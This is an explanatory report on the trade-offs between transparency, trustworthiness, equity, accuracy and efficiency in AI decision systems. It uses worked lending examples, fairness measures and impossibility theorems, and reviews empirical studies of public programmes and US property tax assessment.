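# Transparency, trustworthiness and equity in AI systems: can they be pursued together, and what do they cost in accuracy and efficiency?

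## What do the three goals mean, and what counts as a trade-off?

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a welfare inspector. Governments and standards bodies want such systems to be transparent, trustworthy and equitable. The organisations that run them also want accurate results at a reasonable cost. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether one system can meet all these demands, partly because they use the same words for different things.

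Three documents set out the official demands on AI systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, contains seven requirements, among them transparency, accountability and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". In May 2019, ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and now has 47 adherents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed with a voluntary framework, which includes a chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), listing seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The US text may change, because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress,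 according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

All three lists include transparency and fairness, but none includes efficiency as a separate item. The OECD calls its principles complementary, while NIST expects conflicts and leaves it to people who know the context to resolve them. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, reports broad agreement on the principles but no universally accepted definitions of trustworthiness, which makes it hard to evaluate systems consistently.

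A lender that offers small personal loans can illustrate the terms. It knows each applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and missed payments. A model turns these into a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the model's predictions match the outcomes recorded in the test data. Efficiency is what the lender achieves for the resources it uses. It can mean either the results of the lending programme for each pound or staff hour spent, or the cost of computing the scores.

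### Transparency

Transparency is how much people can learn about what a system does, how it reaches its outputs, and how its makers built and tested it. The lender can provide it in several ways.

One way to make an AI system transparent is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. A points scorecard is the usual example. A lender might add 20 points for five years in the same job, subtract 15 for each missed payment, and approve applicants who score at least 60. An applicant who has the scorecard can work out her own result and see what would have changed it.

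If the lender prefers a model that nobody can follow, such as a large neural network, it can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) describes a popular method of this kind called LIME. To explain one refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The applicant receives the weights for factors such as income and debt. These weights describe the network only as well as the weighted sum matches its outputs for applications close to the original, a property that researchers call fidelity.

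Disclosure about how the lender built the system is a separate matter. It covers where the training data came from, what the lender meant the model to do, how it performed in tests and who approved its use. A lender can publish all of this about a neural network that no one can follow. It can also use a simple scorecard but keep it secret, in which case the simplicity doesn't help the applicant.

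Different people need different things from transparency. The OECD wants anyone harmed by an AI system's output to have enough information to challenge it. A refused applicant would get that information most directly from the scorecard, while a regulator looking for discrimination would learn more from test results broken down by group. NIST uses "explainability" for an account of how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means to the user, so a system it calls "interpretable" need not be simple.

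### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. A lender can survey customers to measure their trust in its credit score, but it can't learn from the survey whether the score works.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill built her argument in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture of March 2009, on the difference between being trusted and deserving trust. Pollsters can easily ask whom the public trusts. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Finding out who deserves trust is much harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Polls don't show who deserves trust either, since people often trust badly. O'Neill's examples were the professionals who entrusted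 billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who feared the measles vaccine more than measles. She concluded that the practical aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. Her later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, called the popular aim of simply having more trust misconceived.

O'Neill argues that to place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in a form they can judge. Audits and other systems of accountability can provide this evidence. They give institutions a reason to behave better and help outsiders decide whom to rely on, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A medical consent form, for example, may hold a doctor to account yet give no useful information to a patient who cannot understand it. O'Neill also pointed out that reported public trust had fallen over the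 same decades in which accountability had grown. This is only a correlation, and she allowed that real malpractice explained some of the decline. Still, it gives some reason to question NIST's assertion that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding.

O'Neill was speaking of people and institutions. A scoring model has no motives and cannot be honest, so an applicant has to judge the model's competence and reliability along with the lender's honesty and motivation. Some philosophers would not apply the word "trust" to a model at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. Defining trust as willingness to rely avoids that dispute.

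The official lists make transparency and fairness parts of trustworthiness. So do Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, a review of 183 publications that groups the field's demands under six requirements. The usage is reasonable for a checklist, but it makes the present question impossible to ask: if an unfair system is untrustworthy by definition, nobody can investigate whether trustworthiness and equity conflict. A narrower meaning avoids this. Trustworthiness then covers four properties:

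- **Reliability:** the score keeps working under the conditions for which the lender built it.
- **Robustness:** it also holds up when conditions change, in a recession for instance, or when applicants try to game it.
- **Privacy:** outsiders cannot use the model to extract borrowers' personal data.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for mistakes and can put them right.

NIST notes that a transparent system may be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that such faults are hard to detect in an opaque one.

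### Equity and its measures

Equity is the goal of distributing a system's benefits, burdens and errors justly among groups of people. What counts as just is a moral question. Cresswell distinguishes procedural fairness, which means treating everyone alike, from substantive fairness, which permits different treatment to make outcomes more comparable. A lender pursues procedural fairness when it applies one cut-off score to everybody, and substantive fairness when it lowers the cut-off for a group that its model underrates.

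Researchers test for equity with fairness measures, which compare a system's decisions or errors between groups. The common ones are all calculated from a table with four cells. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model is meant to predict, here repayment, so the base rates are 80% for group A and 50% for group B.

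| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | True positives: 64 in A, 40 in B | False positives: 6 in A, 15 in B |
| **Refused** | False negatives: 16 in A, 10 in B | True negatives: 14 in A, 35 in B |

"Positive" here means approval, which applicants want. In a welfare inspection system, where being selected is a burden, a positive is a flag for investigation and a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

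| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B | Fairness standard that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved, as a share of all applicants | 70% | 55% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | Approved, as a share of those who would repay | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | Approved, as a share of those who would default | 30% | 30% | Equalised odds, which also requires equal true positive rates |
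| Precision | Those who would repay, as a share of those approved | 91.4% | 72.7% | Predictive parity |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions, as a share of all decisions | 78% | 75% | Accuracy parity |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, which here means the share of approved borrowers who repay. The lender's true and false positive rates are the same for both groups, but its selection rate is 15 points lower for group B, and an approval in group B is a much weaker sign that the borrower will repay. In both groups 30% of the people who would default get a loan, but that is 6 people in group A and 15 in group B, because more people in group B would default. Theorems show that when base rates differ, no system can equalise true positive rates, false positive rates and precision all at once, except in special cases. A claim that a system is fair, or that fairness required a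 large trade-off, therefore means little unless its author names the fairness measure.

Accuracy also needs a careful definition. A plain count of correct decisions gives equal weight to lending to someone who defaults and turning away someone who would repay, although a default may cost the lender far more than the lost interest. If the lender approved everyone in group A, its accuracy there would rise from 78% to 80%, but all 20 defaulters would have loans.

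The lender has to estimate the bottom row of the four-cell table, because people it refused had no loan to repay. The outcomes it does record may also be wrong. The international standard that NIST cites defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Suppose the lender's staff log payments by post several days late, and members of group B more often pay by post. Group B's records will then show more late payments than its members actually made. This is label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcomes that makes one group look worse than it is. A model that reproduces the error will be rated as accurate when its predictions are checked against those records.

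Some inequities do not appear in the table. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but that people with disabilities cannot use. If the lender's application form does not work with a screen reader, blind people who give up on it are not counted in any of the four cells.

### The trade-off frontier

Suppose the lender now tests five models on the same applicants, measuring each model's accuracy and the gap between the groups' true positive rates. A smaller gap is better. The figures are again invented.

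| Model | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in use today) | 75% | 12 points |
| 2 | 73% | 9 points |
| 3 | 78% | 8 points |
| 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 5 | 77% | 3 points |

The trade-off frontier is the set of systems that nobody can improve on one goal without making them worse on another. If these five are the only models available, Models 3, 4 and 5 form the frontier. Model 4 is the most accurate, and moving from it to Model 5 is a real trade-off because it narrows the gap by 7 points but lowers accuracy by 3 points. Models 1 and 2 lie below the frontier because Model 3 is more accurate and has a smaller gap than either.

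Much of the disagreement about trade-offs depends on this distinction, because a before-and-after comparison from one project shows how its results changed but not where the frontier is. If the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 3, accuracy and equity both improve. That shows Model 1 was a poor starting point, not that the two goals do not conflict. If the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2 instead, the gap narrows and accuracy drops, but the drop was avoidable because Model 3 was available. A project in which both goals suffer does not establish a limit either, since a move from Model 3 to Model 2 would have that result.

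The same caution applies to published research. Cresswell examines every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and finds cases in which a method for improving one harms another. These cases are good reasons to test for side effects, but taken individually, most of them concern particular methods. For fairness and robustness, Cresswell also cites work in which carefully chosen interventions supported both.

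Better evidence comes from a search through many systems on the same data, or from a proof. If the search finds a system that is better on both goals, the trade-off is avoidable. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a better system may exist that nobody tried. A proof can show that no system of a certain kind avoids the trade-off, provided its assumptions hold in the case at hand.

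The frontier depends on what the lender can change. With a fixed dataset, it may be unable to narrow the gap without losing accuracy. If it can pay for better records on applicants with short credit histories, it may be able to narrow the gap and improve accuracy together, but the expense counts against efficiency. The frontier also depends on the number of goals. Suppose Model 1 is the points scorecard and the other four are neural networks. The lender has no reason to keep Model 1 if only accuracy and equity count, but adding transparency puts it on the frontier, because it is the only one of the five that applicants can follow.

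## Must a more equitable system be less accurate?

On a fixed set of correct data, a fairness requirement can never make the best available system more accurate, and usually makes it less accurate. Suppose the lender could list every possible rule for approving loans and pick the most accurate. If it then crosses out every rule that breaks demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, the best remaining rule may match its first choice but cannot beat it. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) gives the general result that demanding more fairness never improves performance, and leaves it unchanged only up to the level of fairness that the most accurate rule already has.

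This limit applies only to the best possible rule. A lender below the trade-off frontier can still gain on both goals.

A small example illustrates the loss of accuracy. A lender has 100 applicants from each group and knows each person's chance of repaying, but not who will repay.

| | 80% chance of repaying | 20% chance of repaying | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 50 people | 50 people | 50% |
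| **Group B** | 20 people | 80 people | 32% |

If the lender approves everyone whose chance is above 50%, it makes 70 loans, 50 in group A and 20 in group B. Each decision has an 80% chance of being correct, so accuracy is 80%, and no rule using this information can be more accurate. But the selection rates are 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

To equalise approval rates without changing the total number of loans, the lender approves 35 people from each group. It turns away 15 good prospects in A and lends to 15 poor prospects in B. Each of those 30 decisions now has a 20% chance of being correct instead of 80%, so the lender makes 18 fewer correct decisions out of 200 on average, and accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. The expected number of defaults among the 70 loans rises from 14 to 23.

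How much accuracy is lost depends on the fairness measure. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which start at 80% in group A (40 of the 50 who would repay) and 50% in group B (16 of 32). The way to equalise them that loses the least accuracy is to refuse about 19 more good prospects in A and leave B unchanged. Accuracy falls only to about 74%, but nobody in B benefits.

### Why the best rules use a different cut-off for each group

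The lender reached equal selection rates by raising A's cut-off to 80% and lowering B's to 20%, then drawing lots among the applicants exactly at the cut-off. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that the best rules take this form under several fairness standards. They were writing about judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial, but the reasoning also applies to loans.

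With no fairness requirement, a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is above the break-even point. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 0.5, that point is one in three, whichever group the applicant belongs to. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. The lender then does best by approving the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay, which means setting a cut-off for each group.

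The argument is longer when groups must have equal false positive rates. Suppose a lender's rule approves some poor prospects in a group while refusing better ones. The lender can move loans from the poor prospects to the better ones. Because poor prospects default more often, the lender can make more than one new loan for each one withdrawn without raising the group's false positive rate. The lender then approves more people but no more defaulters, so all the extra loans go to people who repay. The same change improves any rule that lacks a single cut-off within each group.

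Menon and Williamson showed that when a lender doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to, the best rule for demographic parity adjusts the cut-off for each applicant. The more strongly an applicant's other details suggest that she belongs to the favoured group, the better her prospects of repaying must be. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected characteristics at once.

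The most general version so far comes from Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*. Their theorem holds however engineers build the system, and it covers partial as well as full equality, along with other aims such as doing the best for the worst-off group. They also found that an existing training method, tested on US census data, came close to using group-specific cut-offs without access to the protected attribute. Deleting group membership from the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a common standard, which some people think is what fairness means. The law may forbid explicit group cut-offs, and Wilms and Heitz ask whether a black-box model that behaves the same way should then also count as discriminatory in law.

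They also found that, as an exception, the best rule sometimes approves the people *below* a cut-off. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had already shown this for equal precision across groups. Suppose 80% of a group would repay and the lender wants 70% precision in every group. Approving the whole group gives 80% precision, so the lender can get down to 70% only by turning away some of the group's safest applicants.

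Wilms and Heitz showed that the best rule can also favour people who are less likely to succeed when the fairness measure counts the harm done by a wrong approval, as with a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. In an invented population, this happened in one group once they required the gap in average benefit to be below 0.18. Few people would call that fair to the individuals refused, which suggests that a mathematically optimal rule still needs a moral check. The theorem also handles only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds, which requires two rates to match.

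### How large the cost has to be

Menon and Williamson found that making lending decisions fairer greatly reduces their accuracy when the details that predict repayment also reveal an applicant's group. If those details reveal little about the group, the lender may be able to make its decisions much fairer without losing accuracy.

They also proved that, for measures such as the difference in selection rates, each further step towards equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the example above, every step reduces accuracy by the same amount because there are only two kinds of applicant. Real scores are more finely graded, and the first people affected are those near the cut-off, where changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly. A lender may therefore be able to close part of a gap with little loss of accuracy, even if closing all of it would cause a large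 loss.

Making a system more equitable can reduce its accuracy even when groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues constructed two groups with the same average risk but different spreads, and a single cut-off produced unequal selection and false positive rates. Using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they also estimated that if judges detained 30% of defendants, detaining black and white defendants at equal rates would have led to 9% more violent crime by those released than under the safest rule.

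To judge whether a particular system could do better, it helps to know where the frontier lies. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating it. The method needs only each person's group and a "soft label", the person's probability of success. It doesn't require other inputs, such as income or debts, or involve training a fair model.

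The starting point is an older result about the lowest possible error without any fairness requirement. If someone has an 80% chance of repaying, the best guess is wrong 20% of the time. Averaging this smaller probability over everyone gives the minimum error, which is 20% in the example above. The method then adds fairness in four steps:

1. Choose a penalty for inequality. A formula turns it into a cut-off for each group. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, one cut-off rises above 50% by the amount of the penalty and the other falls by the same amount.
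2. Estimate the group sizes and other quantities in the formula from one part of the data.
3. Apply the cut-offs to the rest of the data, and calculate the expected error and the remaining gap from the soft labels.
4. Raise or lower the penalty until the gap reaches the chosen size.

Repeating this for different gaps traces the frontier. With a penalty of 30 percentage points, the formula gives the 80% and 20% cut-offs in the worked example.

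Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with those of several existing methods on synthetic and real data. Their curve generally showed a lower error for the same gap, as expected of an estimate of the best possible result. They attribute the exceptions to a rival method estimating a different limit. Their method gives auditors a useful benchmark, but only if the soft labels are right. These labels often come from a model trained on recorded outcomes, and any systematic error in those records will shift the estimated frontier.

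### Why a system cannot be fair by every measure

Arithmetic prevents a lender from making two groups equal on every fairness measure, even if the lender is willing to give up accuracy. For a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*, let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates and PPV the precision.

- The number of approved people who repay is *N* × *p* × TPR.
- The number of approved people who default is *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR.
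- Precision is the share of approved people who repay, so the number who default divided by the number who repay is (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing the second quantity by the first and setting the result equal to the third gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a public dispute:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are the trivial case where the lender approves nobody and the very demanding case where it never approves anyone who defaults.

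The worked example illustrates the identity. Under the single 50% cut-off, precision is 80% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 80% in A and 50% in B, and the false positive rate is 20% in A and about 6% in B.

The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk by COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both races. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. The Broward County data covered 6,150 black and white defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, and the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With reoffending rates that far apart, a score that was equally precise for both races had to have unequal error rates.

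Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in either group with a score of 70%, 70% succeed, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for successes:** people who go on to succeed have the same average score in both groups.
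- **Balance for failures:** people who go on to fail have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together in only two cases: when prediction is perfect, or when the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. In a group with base rate *p*, let *x* be the average score of those who succeed and *y* the average score of those who fail. Calibration makes the group's average score equal *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or *y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means perfect prediction.

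Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Even when the base rates are equal, the score that is sure to meet all three conditions gives everybody the base rate, which makes it useless. The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms.

Calibration is easy to abuse, though some people conclude that it is the fairness condition to keep because a given score then indicates the same risk for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagined a court where 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The score sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant 20%. It is calibrated for both races, yet a court that detains everyone above 30% will detain only black defendants.

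### When the records are wrong

So far the lender's data have been correct. If the data understate one group's repayments, which is a form of label bias, a more equitable system can be more accurate. Suppose now that each group has 50 people with an 80% chance of repaying and 50 with a 20% chance, but half of group B's repayments are never recorded, perhaps because staff mislay payments that arrive by post. The records will then show repayment rates of 40% and 10% in group B, instead of 80% and 20%.

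A lender that trusts these records will approve only the 50 good prospects in A. If it must treat the groups equally, it will approve the best 50 in each.

| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only A's best 50 | 77.5% | 65% |
| Approve the best 50 in each group | 72.5% | 80% |

Measured against the faulty records, the fairness requirement appears to lower accuracy by 5 points, but it actually raises accuracy by 15. The argument about removing options still holds for accuracy measured against those records, because the constraint prevents the lender from choosing the rule that fits them best.

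Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness requirement will correct such errors. They imagined a lender that looks for the most accurate rule on biased records, subject to equal opportunity. In the example, the best 50 in each group include 80% of the recorded repayers in both A and B. The missing repayments are spread evenly over B's repayers, so B has fewer recorded repayers but the percentage stays the same. The right rule therefore meets the equal opportunity requirement even on the faulty records. The lender can refuse everyone in B only if it also refuses everyone in A, which lowers recorded accuracy to 62.5%. The requirement thus leads the lender to choose the right rule without knowing that its records are wrong.

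Other fairness standards are less dependable. The right rule would fail equalised odds here, because on the records 40% of B's apparent defaulters get loans, against 20% of A's. Demographic parity works in this example but fails when successful members of B are missing from the data. If half of them are missing and prediction is otherwise perfect, the right rule approves a third of B's remaining records and half of A's, so it appears to violate demographic parity.

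Blum and Stangl's guarantee holds only if group A is large enough, and outcomes predictable enough, for the reliable data to outweigh the faulty data. For example, requiring equal opportunity yields the right rule at any level of label bias short of total if B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. B is half the population in the worked example, so this simple guarantee doesn't cover it, but the example does meet the exact condition. The result also assumes unlimited data and, more importantly, that the two groups truly have equal base rates and are equally predictable. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and bias, but still assumes that the truly most accurate rule is fair.

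Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), varied the amount of bias in controlled data and found that the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once they accounted for the bias when measuring accuracy. Dutta, Varshney and colleagues, in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), proved that for any biased dataset there are "ideal" distributions on which the same classifier achieves both the best fairness and the best accuracy. Their proof does not show that the lender's actual applicants follow such a distribution.

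More recent experiments suggest that label bias deserves more attention than it gets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets, including credit records and chest X-rays, and altered the training data by removing members of the disadvantaged group or changing some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the literature had led them to expect, while false labels did more, especially when other details in the data revealed who belonged to the group. The experiment measures only the effect of the errors they added, though, and any errors in the original records remained in the test data.

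The lender's records alone cannot show whether the trade-off is real. They would look exactly the same whether group B's good prospects really repay 40% of the time or some of their repayments went unrecorded. The fairness requirement lowers accuracy by 5 points in the first case and raises it by 15 in the second. Anyone who calls the trade-off real or an illusion is therefore making a factual claim about how the records came about.

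Outside evidence can help. The lender could trace a sample of late payments through the bank, or compare its records with another lender's. For crime, Blum and Stangl point to offences that groups appear to commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. This matters for the Broward County estimates because "violent crime" in those data means arrests for violent crime. If police were more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, the true effect of equal detention rates would differ from the 9% estimate.

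### When nobody sees the outcome

Even a lender with perfect records never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects courts, which cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The uncertainty can be large. In the first worked example, the lender made 70 loans, and 56 borrowers repaid. It doesn't know whether the other 130 applicants would have repaid. If all of them would have, only 56 of its 200 decisions were correct, or 28%. If none would have, 186 were correct, or 93%. The true figure is 80%, but the lender can't work that out from its loan records.

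Some fairness measures are misleading when calculated only for people who got loans. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, showed that the equal opportunity gap between two groups of borrowers is always zero. Every borrower who would repay has, by definition, been approved, so the true positive rate is 100% for both groups however unfair the lender has been. A model's predictions can fill in the missing outcomes for people who were refused, but they can distort the gap if the model makes larger errors for one group or the lender refuses that group more often.

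Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, asked what can still be learned about the frontier. They measured accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the difference in selection rates. Even with no assumptions about how the lender had chosen whom to approve, which is where they began, the available outcomes sometimes prove that the current rule is off the frontier. For example, a lender might approve a type of applicant who mostly defaults in both groups. If it refused some of these applicants, so that both groups' approval rates fell by the same amount, it would improve accuracy in both groups without widening the gap, regardless of whether the people it had already refused would have repaid. When the current rule is provably off the frontier, Liu and colleagues can construct a single replacement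 that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

Locating the whole frontier requires stronger assumptions. One is that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to repay. This fails if a loan officer acted on unrecorded information, such as an impression from an interview. Another is that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. A lender with a strict cut-off violates this assumption because it has no repayment outcomes for anyone below the cut-off.

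The lender could fill the gap by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. It would then see whether people below the cut-off repay, and could test the accuracy and fairness of its decisions. There would be some extra defaults, which would lose the lender money and leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay.

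## How much accuracy do real programmes lose when they are made more equitable?

In some of the best-documented cases, a public programme could have become much more equitable with almost no loss of accuracy. These cases share features that keep the loss small, and researchers have measured clear losses in other settings.

### Four programmes with a fixed number of places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Three came from work with public agencies in Kansas, California and El Salvador. The fourth is hypothetical and uses public data from DonorsChoose, a US website where teachers ask for donations. It would advise projects that are likely to go unfunded.

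| Programme | Records | Outcome the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | 61,192 people | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspection, San Jose | 4,593 properties | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 801,242 students | Not returning next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students old for their grade, and others |
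| Education crowdfunding | 210,310 projects | Not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and better-off schools |

They measured accuracy as precision among those selected. In Kansas, that is the share of the 500 people chosen for outreach who would otherwise have been booked into jail. They measured fairness using recall, also called the true positive rate, which is the share of a group's people in need that the programme reaches. They argued that recall suits programmes that offer help, where the main concern is missing someone who needs it.

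They equalised recall by giving each group its own cut-off, in three steps:

1. Train many models on old records and score a later set of people whose outcomes are already known.
2. Rank the people in each group by score, and go down the lists until recall is equal and all the places are full. This settles how many places each group gets.
3. Retrain the model on newer records, and apply the same division of places to a still later set of people.

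The last step tests whether a division that worked in the past still works a year or so later, which is what an agency needs to know. The researchers repeated the exercise over five to ten periods for each programme.

Without the adjustment, every programme had a large gap. Recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for others, as would happen if the programme reached 15% of white people at risk and 10% of everyone else. In El Salvador the disparity was as high as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps on the later data and changed average precision by at most one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. The differences in precision were not statistically significant, but with so few periods a test could easily miss a small loss, so the one-point figure is more informative.

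More elaborate methods did no better. Choosing the best model separately for each group gave erratic results for Hispanic residents, probably because they made up about 11% of the Kansas data and a model can look good by luck on a small group. A training method that penalises unequal errors also failed to balance recall, since it equalises errors across the whole population rather than among the 500 people at the top of the list.

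Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy was small because places were scarce. People just above and just below a high cut-off are nearly all likely to need help, so swapping one for another makes little difference. Suppose an agency moves 40 of its 500 places from people with a 50% chance of the outcome to people with a 48% chance. It can expect to make 0.8 fewer correct choices, which lowers precision by 0.16 percentage points. A programme with many more places has to set lower cut-offs, and may need bigger adjustments there to close the same gap. The loss could also be larger where a model predicts much better for one group than for another. In Kansas, though, precision held up at every list size the team tried.

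The result has other limits. All four programmes offer help or protection, whereas when a court decides whom to detain, the main worry is false positives, which equal recall would not address. The tests also treated the agencies' records as accurate, but jail bookings, like the Broward County arrests, depend partly on what the police do. The adjustment relies on explicit cut-offs for each group, which the law may not allow in lending or hiring.

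### Property tax, where both goals improved

US property tax is a much larger test, in which accuracy and equity usually improved together. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, from about 95% of counties. In 98% of counties, assessors overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a larger share of their home's value in tax.

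The main measure of accuracy was the average percentage error. One of the fairness measures divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The errors are 20% and 10%, which average 15%. The two homes' ratios of assessment to price are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05, and the ratio of the totals is 0.95. Dividing 1.05 by 0.95 gives about 1.11. Anything above 1.03 counts as regressive, meaning that the tax takes a larger share of the value of cheaper homes.

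One experiment compared two models in each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about a home, such as its size and age, and the other using every characteristic on file. With the fuller model, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. A second experiment added public Census data about the neighbourhood, excluding race and ethnicity, to the assessments that counties actually use. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, with 229 improving on both and 9 showing a trade-off. These success rates exclude counties where only one measure or neither changed significantly, which were the majority in both experiments.

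Accuracy and equity go together here because one kind of mistake harms both. An assessor who knows little about a home will guess something near the local average, which is too much for a cheap home and too little for an expensive one. Better information spreads the estimates out. Smith and colleagues showed that if two models have the same average estimate, one with both a smaller squared error and more widely spread estimates is also fairer by one of their measures.

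More accurate assessments can still make a property tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal corrects an error, but if most corrections reduce the bills of people with expensive homes, the tax becomes more regressive.

This is what "domain dependent" means in the title. Fairness in property assessment means taxing each home in proportion to its price, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. But a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would still fail demographic parity if two groups repaid at different rates, because it would approve them at different rates. Most assessors' offices also had plenty of room to improve, since only 16% used statistical valuation models in a 2019 survey. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs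 may be more common among offices already near the frontier. About a quarter of the offices surveyed said they did not use statistical models partly because they are hard to explain to taxpayers.

### Comparisons of bias-reduction methods

Developers can also make a system more equitable by using published methods that alter the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Recent comparisons show that the loss of accuracy varies a great deal between methods. In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested 12 methods on seven health datasets with six types of model. Reducing unfairness often lowered performance, but some methods made models considerably fairer with very little loss.

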